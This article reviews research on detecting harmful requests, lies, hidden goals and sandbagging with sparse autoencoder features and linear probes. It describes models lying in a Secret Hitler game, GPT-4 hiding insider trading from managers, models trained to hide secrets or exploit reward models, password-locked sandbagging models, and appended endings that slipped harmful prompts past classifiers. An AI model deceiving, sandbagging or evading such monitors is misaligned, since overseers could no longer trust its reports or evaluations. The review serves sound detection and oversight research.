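The researchers, most of them at MIT, collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. The study therefore tests SAE features as general inputs to classifiers more than as safety tools. The researchers used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

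For the main test, they started with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. Choosing on validation data guards against lucky results, since anyone who tries enough SAEs and reports the one with the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by chance.

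With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe scored best on validation for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then cut the training data to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive cases from 5 to 95 percent. Under some of these conditions, SAE probes scored best on validation for up to 40 tasks, but adding them still did not improve the average test score.

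In two other conditions, the researchers compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, because the validation data would have been a poor guide to test performance. They flipped up to half of the training labels in one condition and changed the test data in the other, for example by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression did better on average in both. In one of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

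A Google DeepMind team tested harmful requests specifically. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. They tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. (Two of the authors also worked on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two results are not fully independent.)

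To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts and reserved two of the six jailbreaks for the final test. They also made some harmful-looking prompts harmless by asking the model only to count the words in the text or, in the final test, to list synonyms for some of the words. A detector that only recognised alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts.

A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data, and about 0.999 on the shifted prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. With around 20 features, the SAE probe fitted that data and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the shifted ones. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

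The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered AUROC by less than 0.003 on familiar data. On the shifted prompts, it lowered AUROC by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope SAEs and 0.039 with the chat-trained ones. The share of harmful-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20 or 25. Some of the useful information must have been in the reconstruction error, because the probe could use the whole reconstruction and was not limited to a few features.

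Partly because of these results, the team decided to put less effort into fundamental SAE research. They still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained behaviour.

Linear probes may be much less reliable than DeepMind's score of 0.999 implies, but they still outperformed SAE features in a stricter test. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), from the security company Zenity, tested linear probes for malicious prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. Their AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collection of datasets, but 0.912 when every test prompt came from a dataset that the probe had never seen. SAE features scored 0.838 on this stricter test.

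### Why the results differ

Pooling explains much of the disagreement. Taking the maximum across tokens suits SAE features because each feature is supposed to mean something by itself, so its highest value shows how clearly a concept appeared anywhere in the prompt. The individual numbers in a raw activation have no such meaning, and taking the maximum of each one separately can combine values from unrelated tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this worked poorly, and they argue that Bricken and colleagues put raw activations at a disadvantage by pooling them this way.

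An attention probe is a better way to use raw activations from the whole prompt. It learns two lists of weights, q and v, and computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (v · xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) ÷ Σᵤ exp(q · xᵤ)

Here v scores the activation at each token t, while q determines how much that token counts. On a random subset of their tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the success of SAE probes depended heavily on whether their rivals could do this:

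| Inputs to the SAE probe | Inputs to the competing methods | Tasks on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or maximum, whichever validated better | Last token or attention probe, whichever validated better | 8.7% |

The middle row resembles Gallifant and colleagues' comparison. Pooling matters less when the relevant information is already concentrated at one token. Smith and colleagues saw little benefit from pooling, and suspect that evidence of harmful intent accumulates in Gemma at the token marking the end of the user's message.

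The performance of SAE probes also depends on how complex the concept is. They tend to do well when a single feature closely matches the target, as with "living room" in English. Harmful intent is much more complex, because it covers requests with little vocabulary in common and people disagree about its limits.

The comparison is more complicated when labels are wrong. CoLA is a standard dataset of English sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one SAE feature often fired on clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25 percent of the original labels. On the mislabelled sentences, this feature was more accurate than a probe with 128 features, which was more accurate than logistic regression on raw activations. A classifier with only one feature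 has little capacity to learn the annotators' mistakes.

This did not make the feature a better grammar detector overall. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse on sentences whose original labels were correct. In the wider experiment with randomly flipped labels, features did not help on average. Unlike random errors, real annotators' errors may follow patterns that a flexible probe can pick up.

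Converting feature strengths to ones and zeros worked well for Gallifant and colleagues but made no significant difference for Kantamneni and colleagues, perhaps because they studied different tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes that used the newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

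### Does a failed probe show that SAEs have failed?

Smith and colleagues suggested several explanations for their result and thought that more than one was probably right. Harmful intent might not reduce to a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could not capture it well in a few features. It might be a simple concept that current SAEs split messily across features. The SAE's dictionary might lack some of the necessary directions. Or the SAE might represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as it represents real signs of harm, so limiting a classifier to a few features would not steer it toward the right ones.

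If the features are untidy or missing, better training might fix them. If harmful intent is not a simple combination of concepts, the problem is more fundamental. If accidental patterns are to blame, that would be a reason to have people inspect the chosen features and remove the irrelevant ones. The reconstruction experiment suggests that something was missing, and that this is at least part of the explanation.

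In comments on the post, Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the test was weak evidence about SAEs themselves. Marks argued that it really tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a classifier using a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary probe. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a classifier may use.

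Nanda, one of the DeepMind authors, replied that the team also changed direction because of other failed applications and known defects in SAEs. Nanda would have accepted features that performed nearly as well as the probe, but took a large gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept or because the SAE was poor.

Another commenter questioned using the benchmark's labels as the target, because the model's concept of harmfulness may differ slightly from the benchmark's. An SAE could represent the model's concept faithfully and still perform worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter suggested predicting something the model itself would do, such as refusing a request.

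Marks's argument is convincing for classifiers that use only a few features, but it does not explain the accuracy lost when the probe used the full reconstruction, which is a shortcoming of the SAEs themselves. The dispute matters little to someone who only needs a detector for harmful requests, because the linear probe did better and took far fewer resources to build.

### When computing power or labels are scarce

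Few detectors need less compute to run than a linear probe. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe covering every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a monitor would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. In tests with a fixed set of jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, Anthropic's probes were about as robust as the classifiers it had made by fine-tuning whole language models.

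SAE probes can still be attractive to a developer who already has a good dictionary. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025), by Tillman and Mossing of OpenAI, compared several kinds of monitor on a version of OpenAI's own GPT-4o. They tested for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews.

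They preferred to add a question to the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and train a linear probe on the activation just before the model would answer. This needed fewer labelled examples than the alternatives and still worked well on data that differed from the training data, but it requires running the model again on every passage. When that took too much compute, the best option was usually an SAE probe with maximum pooling, which outperformed a linear probe on the last token. For harassment, a probe using as few as 10 SAE features was competitive when there was enough training data.

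The advantage of SAE probes was less consistent on new kinds of text. In two of the four shifts that Tillman and Mossing tried, SAE probes did worse than linear probes that had matched them on familiar data. Maximum pooling also reduced performance on film reviews, where the last token seemed to contain most of the useful information. The comparison left out attention probes, the most obvious competitor because they use the whole passage without a second run of the model. The SAE had about half a million features and was trained on well over 100 billion tokens, and that much training is only worthwhile if the developer can use the SAE for many detectors.

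*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026), from the company Mercity, describes *TopicScope*, a system that labels the topic of every token while a model is still writing. Mallagundla and Patel trained it to distinguish seven business topics, including law, finance and healthcare. It does not detect harm, but a safety monitor could work in the same way.

The researchers used 150 SAE features from each of ten layers of Gemma 3 4B, for a total of 1,500 inputs, compared with 25,600 in the raw activations from those layers. The SAE made little difference to detection performance. When they used topic labels to choose the features, two of their three detector designs scored about the same with features as with raw activations (for example, 96.4 and 96.3 percent F1). The third scored about two points lower with features.

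The detectors that used features had 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, while those that used raw activations had 7.6 to 20.7 million. Computing the 1,500 features takes another 3.8 million parameters, which narrows the gap but does not close it. The feature detectors are smaller only if they keep just the necessary parts of the encoders, since the ten complete SAEs have 839 million parameters. Mallagundla and Patel did not try compressing the raw activations to 1,500 numbers by a simpler method, which might have reduced the size just as much.

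The case for SAE features is stronger when there are no labelled examples of harm. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* tested one detector that learned only from safe text. Switching it from raw activations to SAE features raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. That is a large improvement, but probes trained with labels still score far higher.

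Beyond harmful requests, the Japanese company Rakuten has used SAE probes to detect personal data. In an early comparison on deceptive behaviour, linear probes did better.

### Finding flaws in datasets

Researchers on both sides of the argument agree that SAE features are useful for finding mistakes in the data used to train detectors. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the best features for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones appeared to fire on question marks. Smith and colleagues investigated and found that the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless dataset contained questions. A detector could therefore have scored well by treating every question as safe.

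They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The linear probe also benefited from the correction, so the SAE contributed to its near-perfect score. An SAE from another model can also reveal such flaws, because they are in the text. A team could check a dataset with Gemma's features, then train a detector on that dataset for a larger model that has no SAEs.

Simpler methods can find some of the same dataset flaws as SAEs. In a dataset for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE feature for full stops and other punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82. The AI-written passages were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. When the researchers ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it scored highest on punctuation, which revealed the same problem. Logistic regression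 also exposed the labelling errors in CoLA.

SAEs are still more convenient for this job because websites such as Neuronpedia already provide labels and examples. They may also reveal more, since an SAE probe shows each feature's contribution separately. A linear probe has only one direction to examine, so a large flaw could mask a smaller one.

Bricken and colleagues showed that an unnoticed flaw in synthetic data can let harmful prompts past a classifier. In their data, a feature for academic formatting instructions, such as word limits and italics, was associated with harmless prompts. They wrote three endings that activated this feature and added each one to 300 harmful prompts. The SAE classifier and the raw-activation classifier both labeled almost all of the 900 altered prompts harmless. For comparison, they also looked for weaknesses using the largest weights in the raw-activation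 classifier. This led them to try polite endings that thanked the model for its help, but most of the harmful prompts with those endings were still caught.

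## Can they catch a model that lies or hides a goal?

So far, SAE features have not reliably detected when a model is lying. Features with labels such as "deception" mostly did not activate while models lied, and classifiers built on many features did no better than linear probes. Linear probes also have serious problems, especially with lies that nobody told the model to tell. SAEs look more useful in audits, where investigators search a model for a hidden goal, but simpler methods often work at least as well.

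### What counts as a lie

A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken rather than lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a common definition of a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. The model must hold that belief when it makes the statement, because otherwise a detector would have nothing to find.

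Instructed lies are the easiest to collect. For example, a researcher checks that a model knows which country a city is in, tells it to answer incorrectly, and labels the answer a lie. It is less clear whether false statements in role-play are lies, because a model that takes on a character may sincerely adopt the character's beliefs. The most worrying lies serve the model's own aims, such as hiding a goal it acquired in training.

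Such lies are hard to collect, so researchers often try to train models further to produce them, but the result can be ambiguous. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might produce the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models trained to conceal something and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, so a detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying may be correct.

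### Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests models in a game where lying is the easiest way to win, and leaves aside the question of belief. The four researchers were independent and had no computing budget. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which a hidden minority tries to get its leader elected. They gave each model an invented transcript of the first five rounds and told it that it was the Fascist leader. In the sixth round, other players demanded to know whether it was a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbade lying in speeches, but the model was also told that nobody could check and that the new president could pardon offenders.

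All 38 models lied at least once. So did all six models that played a version with snails and slugs in place of the political terms. In its visible reasoning, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that the system couldn't verify its answer and concluded that it should claim to be a Liberal.

Lying at least once is a low bar, and each model had between 2 and 30 trials. xAI's Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials. The prompt also opened with an order to play ruthlessly to win, so the researchers do not claim that the models deceived anyone spontaneously. These lies fall between instructed lies and lies that serve a model's own aim.

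The researchers then examined Gemma Scope features whose automatic labels mentioned deception. Features for betrayal, manipulation, political falsehoods and misinformation in the news did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy activated reliably. A monitor that relied on the deception labels would have missed most of the lies, perhaps because those features respond to stories about deceit.

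This is a useful warning, but DeLeeuw and colleagues give no firing rates and no comparison with speeches in which a model told the truth, so the study can't show how well the features would work as a detector. The secrecy feature may have fired because the game is about secret roles, in which case it would fire on honest speeches too. The team also tested lies from an earlier experiment, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading from its managers. The deception features mostly did not fire on those lies either. But GPT-4 wrote them, so this test shows only whether Gemma's features respond to deceptive text, not whether they fire when Gemma itself deceives.

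### Turning the features up and down

If a feature controls deception, turning it down should make the model more honest. To test this, the team used Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and the game about snails and slugs. They hand-picked more than 100 features whose labels concerned deception, lying, concealment, identity and similar topics, and pushed them toward their minimum or maximum. Llama still claimed to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Adjusting a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the controls worked for some concepts.

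The paper's appendix lists three exceptions. Turning down three features at once occasionally stopped the lying but badly damaged the model's coherence. Turning up a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. Turning up a feature labeled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies, although the label doesn't suggest any connection to honesty.

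The failed attempts to suppress lying may be weaker evidence than they appear. If the deception features were already near zero in Llama, as they were in Gemma, turning them down would have changed almost nothing. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that the features behind strategic lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that switching them off disrupts the model's play as well.

*Cyclic Ablation* (Kapelko, 2025) tried to remove deception features permanently from DistilGPT-2, a very small model with 82 million parameters. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko deleted up to 50 features that fired more strongly on false statements than on true ones, then trained the model on false statements. The deception score dropped after each deletion and recovered during the training. Some recovery is unsurprising, since the training taught the model to produce falsehoods again. The score also measured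 how strongly features fired, not how often the model made false statements. Without a comparison that deletes random features, the experiment is weak evidence about whether deception has a fixed location in the network.

### The insider-trading test

DeLeeuw and colleagues got more encouraging results when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, acting as a stock trader, to use inside information. They then sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade but did not make it, or refused. Refusals were the most common.

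The researchers compared the SAE activations using t-SNE, which plots complex data as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar items close together. Trades and refusals formed visibly separate clusters with SAEs for both an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the 70-billion-parameter model. They concluded that large groups of unlabelled features might help with risk assessment even where individual labels fail.

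This is not evidence of lie detection, because neither making a trade nor refusing one is a lie. In the original experiment, the trader deceived its managers later, when it reported to them. The features that best separated the two groups in the smaller model concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features would probably fire on any response that places an order, honest or not, and a keyword search might separate the groups just as well.

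The team published plots but no detection scores on held-out prompts. Held-out scores matter here because each SAE had about 65,000 features and there were only 149 prompts, so some features will differ sharply between any two groups by chance.

### Features against raw activations

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison at the University of Bonn. They trained the same kinds of probe on either Gemma 2 27B's raw activations at layer 31 or the 131,072 features of the Gemma Scope SAE for that layer. The training data included 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test data came from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection covering several quite different situations.

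In one set, the model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, a model trained to keep the user's gender secret denies knowing it. The other two sets put the model under "harm pressure", in contexts such as helping to build a biological weapon. There it either picks an answer it knows to be wrong or denies having hazardous knowledge. (Deliberate underperformance on tests is a subject for the next section.)

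The table gives the AUROC of an ordinary linear probe, trained with logistic regression, and of a "ceiling" probe. The ceiling probe is trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. It also reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

| Lie | Linear probe, raw | Linear probe, SAE | Ceiling, raw | Ceiling, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
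| False claims about itself | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer under harm pressure | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Switching to SAE features made little difference, and neither version was much use outside the first set. The ceiling scores suggest that the activations contain relevant information, at least for someone who already has labelled examples of exactly the right kind of lie. Some of that advantage may come from quirks of each dataset.

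An AUROC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, because the probe usually rates an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. The effect was stronger in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, where a linear probe on raw activations scored 0.13 to 0.14 on denials of hazardous knowledge. Reversing the probe's scores would make it fairly accurate, but nobody would know to do that without labelled examples. Moustafa and colleagues think the internal pattern for a plain fabrication may be the opposite of the pattern for a denial under safety pressure. The probe might also be responding to something other than honesty, since a model that denies knowing how to make a weapon sounds much like one refusing to help.

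The researchers name harm pressure as the main exception to their finding of no clear gain from SAE features, but the exception is slight. With features, no probe's AUROC rose by more than 0.01 in the wrong-answer set, and every probe got worse in the hazardous-knowledge set. Recall, the share of lies caught at a fixed cut-off, improved more, rising from 0.20 to 0.36 for one type of probe. But recall can rise simply because a detector flags more responses overall, including honest ones.

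Some of the test labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues found labelling errors in the harm-pressure data. They also tested a Liars' Bench model that was supposed to believe its user was male, and it acted on that belief in only 49 percent of new situations. Bad labels would lower the scores of both kinds of probe, so they don't explain why SAE features failed to help.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had already reached a similar result. Its 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, found that probes on raw activations did better than probes on SAE features. It also reported that linear probes caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a mistake in the code that set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered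 the figure to 73.2 percent. The detector is therefore much weaker than reported, but the mistake gives no reason to think that the SAE probes were better.

### Features that flip

SAEs may still help researchers see what changes inside a model when someone tells it to lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* They asked each model to label simple factual statements "True" or "False" under three prompts, one telling it to be honest, one neutral, and one telling it to be dishonest and judge the statement incorrectly. On one group of statements, Llama's accuracy was 97 percent under the honest prompt and 10 percent under the dishonest one.

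The team averaged the SAE features at the last token before the answer and compared the averages across prompts. One of their measures was

overlap = (features active under both prompts) ÷ (features active under either prompt)

In Llama, the overlap between the honest and neutral prompts stayed above 0.80 in every layer, but the overlap between the honest and dishonest prompts fell sharply from layer 10 to layer 16. A few features fired almost only under one type of prompt, including one in layer 16 for the honest prompt and one in layer 32 for the dishonest prompt. Long and colleagues consider such features a good basis for future deception detectors.

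They did not test one, however, and they did not alter the features to see whether the answers changed. The main problem is that the prompts differ. The dishonest prompt contains words such as "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and the team measured the features after the model had read those words but before it had answered. A feature could therefore track the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. The experiment's data would allow a simple check, because the models sometimes gave the right answer despite the dishonest prompt. If the switch-like features fired just as strongly in those cases, they would be tracking the instruction.

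*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that probes at the last token of the prompt found little sign of spontaneous deception, so a signal that appears there for instructed lies may be missing when the model deceives without instruction. Probes trained on instructed lies were also worse at detecting spontaneous ones than probes trained on spontaneous examples.

### Lies that nobody asked for

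The gap between instructed and spontaneous lies is a problem for linear probes as well as SAEs. It is especially clear in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The study was mainly about using a lie detector to choose which responses a more careful labeller should check during training. (Whether a model learns to evade such a detector is a question for a later section.)

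The detectors were linear probes on the model's middle layer. In the scenarios, a user asks an AI system about damaging information it has, such as that hackers have stolen a hotel's guest data. The researchers usually collected deceptive answers by instructing the model to deceive, but some models gave them without that instruction. These spontaneous answers made up 271 of 2,979 deceptive test responses for Llama 3.1 8B and 122 of 2,928 for Llama 3.3 70B.

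Hollinsworth and colleagues calculated the chance that a deceptive answer scored above a truthful answer to the same prompt, which controls for differences between scenarios. For instructed lies, it was between 0.90 and 1.00. For spontaneous lies, probes trained on the model's own answers achieved 0.61 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger, while probes trained on answers from an existing dataset achieved 0.54 and 0.53. At the cut-off the team used, the detector flagged 9 percent of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2 percent of the larger one's.

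This weakness did not show in the overall scores because fewer than one lie in ten was spontaneous. With both kinds of lie together, AUROC was 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger.

The spontaneous lies were also subtler, so the researchers do not take the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken. Many of these answers misled by leaving something out or describing it gently. In one scenario, where explosives disguised as religious objects had passed through a checkpoint, the answer labeled deceptive disclosed this in almost the same words as the truthful one. Another language model had supplied the labels, and some of the "lies" the detector missed may hardly have been lies. A fairer comparison would use instructed and spontaneous lies that are equally blatant.

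### Models trained to keep a secret

Cooney and colleagues tried to make the labels more trustworthy by training 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could check. The models, based on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion parameters, write out their reasoning before they answer. One believes its user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses the feminine "allée". Others invent academic citations or deliberately do badly at mathematics. The team kept only responses in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

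They tested several detectors on these models and, for comparison, on instructed lies. None used an SAE. One was the Apollo probe, and another was a probe on the model's activations as it answered the question "did you lie?" A third detector checked for unusual patterns in the model's confidence as it answered 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table gives the median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives 0.5.

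| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 means that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But the team had set the cut-off using ordinary chatbot responses, and that cut-off was wrong for these models, so the probe's classifications were little better than guesses.

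Training a model to keep secrets seems to have made its lies harder to detect, particularly for the "did you lie?" probe. That probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 when the team gave an ordinary model written instructions to hide the user's gender, but much lower on models trained to keep secrets. The other two detectors did badly even with written instructions, so the kind of secret was part of the problem for them.

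A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained secrets. The comparison favors this method because the researchers chose the test cases by checking that the reasoning revealed the belief. The method also depends on models continuing to reason openly.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in larger, more capable models. It is unclear whether the same holds for trained or spontaneous lies.

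Even with better labels, researchers can test detectors this way only on lies that some method can already expose. To show that a model is lying, they need evidence of what it believes, and getting that evidence is itself a form of lie detection.

### Searching for a hidden goal

Cooney and colleagues consider current lie detectors far too weak to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a harmful goal". They are more hopeful about lie detectors as one source of clues in an audit. SAEs should have a better chance there, because an auditor has time to follow up false leads and does not need a feature that fires on every lie.

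The most encouraging evidence for these methods comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), an Anthropic-led study by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. The researchers taught a language model about errors in how reward models score chatbot answers, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. Four teams who knew nothing about the training or the goal then investigated the model.

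Three teams found the hidden goal. Between them they used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the model's training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not find the goal. SAEs therefore helped investigators find something they had not known to look for, which is the advantage Peng and colleagues claim for SAEs.

The audit doesn't show that the SAEs were necessary. The fourth team had neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, and either lack could explain its failure. Searching the training data may be powerful by itself when someone has planted the goal there, as the researchers had in this case. Few outsiders would have a commercial model's training data.

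Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues later compared the tools more directly in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret. SAEs helped, but writing the beginning of a revealing answer and having the model continue it usually worked best. That method needs no access to the model's internals, although some commercial services do not allow it.

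*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and do not disclose it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, including SAEs. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model and collected its answers. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not improve the agent's results, so part of the difficulty may be using the evidence.

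## Can they reveal dangerous capabilities, including ones a model conceals?

There is little evidence so far that SAEs or circuit tracing can reveal a dangerous capability. In the closest test, on models that secretly underperformed, researchers found some suspicious SAE features but did not check whether models that were not underperforming would show equally suspicious ones. Other researchers have used features to suppress hazardous knowledge or to study how models recognise tests, but neither use shows that an auditor could identify a model's abilities from its features.

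### How capabilities are normally measured

Developers and government institutes mostly measure dangerous capabilities by giving a model tasks and scoring the results. Some of these tests are exams, such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Others are practical, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find hidden text in a computer system. Some developers' safety plans call for stronger safeguards once a model does well enough on tests like these.

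A low score can also come from a poor prompt or from sandbagging, and a model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through training that removes open refusals but leaves quiet underperformance. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail.

Internal evidence might reveal that a model is concealing a capability. If the model works out the right answer but gives a wrong one, its activations might still contain the right one. Some features might fire when the model recognises a test, and others when it makes a deliberate mistake. Any of these signs would suggest that the model's score is too low, but an auditor would still need another method to find out how capable the model is.

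### The sandbagging game

Taylor and colleagues, all from the UK AI Security Institute or FAR.AI except one co-author at Anthropic, tested the available methods in a game. A red team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform. A blue team of three or four people then tried to identify which ones.

The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the models still had the hidden ability. Cedar underperformed on many tasks. With its password, its score rose from 75 to 90 percent on a set of reasoning problems and from 31 to 58 percent on capture-the-flag exercises. Oak underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, where its score rose from 28 to 41 percent with its password. Oak's password was a two-space indent, instead of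 the usual four, in the description of its tools.

The red team also gave some models harmless quirks to cause false alarms. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging. A judgment counted as correct if that confidence was at least 90 percent for a sandbagging model or no more than 50 percent for a harmless one.

| Model | What it did | Confidence, first phase | Confidence, second phase |
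|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless, but overused double negatives and repeated multiple-choice options | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on capture-the-flag exercises and had Baobab's quirks | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

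In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and use linear probes. It classified only Oak correctly, and concluded that Cedar was the one model fit for release. Its mistake about Yew is especially telling, because the team had been given the original Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model for comparison. It expected Yew to be more capable and read ordinary incompetence as suspicious. (The rules rewarded extreme answers, so the team was probably less certain than these figures suggest.)

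In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. For each task it tried, the team trained the model on a single correct answer written by a stronger model. Cedar's score on the reasoning problems jumped from 75 to 92 percent, which revealed that it had been hiding its ability. The team classified two of the five models correctly this time, Cedar and Maple, but misclassified Oak because it had no time to train it on capture-the-flag exercises. Later analysis showed that such training would have raised Oak's score from 28 to 64 percent.

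Training also improved some harmless models, including Baobab, which gained 10 percentage points on graduate-level science questions, so a large gain does not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train on the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. This requires correct answers, which may be impossible to supply for open-ended research. A model with its own reasons to sandbag might also perform well during training and underperform again afterwards.

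### Why the searchers distrusted a probe that worked

The blue team had good evidence against Cedar in the first phase. It had trained linear probes on true and false statements, which a model processed after being told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were well above the trusted model's on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent rise. Analysis after the game confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had its password, both among questions it answered correctly and among those it got wrong.

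The blue team did not rely on this result because it could not tell whether the probes had learned to detect deception or some other difference between the training examples. The red team had made this harder by training Baobab and Oak to use double negatives and repeat multiple-choice options, two quirks it had seen set off deception probes. The blue team noticed that these quirks were setting off the probes but had no clean way to remove their effect.

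Comparing different models was also difficult, because a probe's normal score varies from model to model. The team corrected for this with a baseline:

adjusted score = score on the test − score on ordinary conversations

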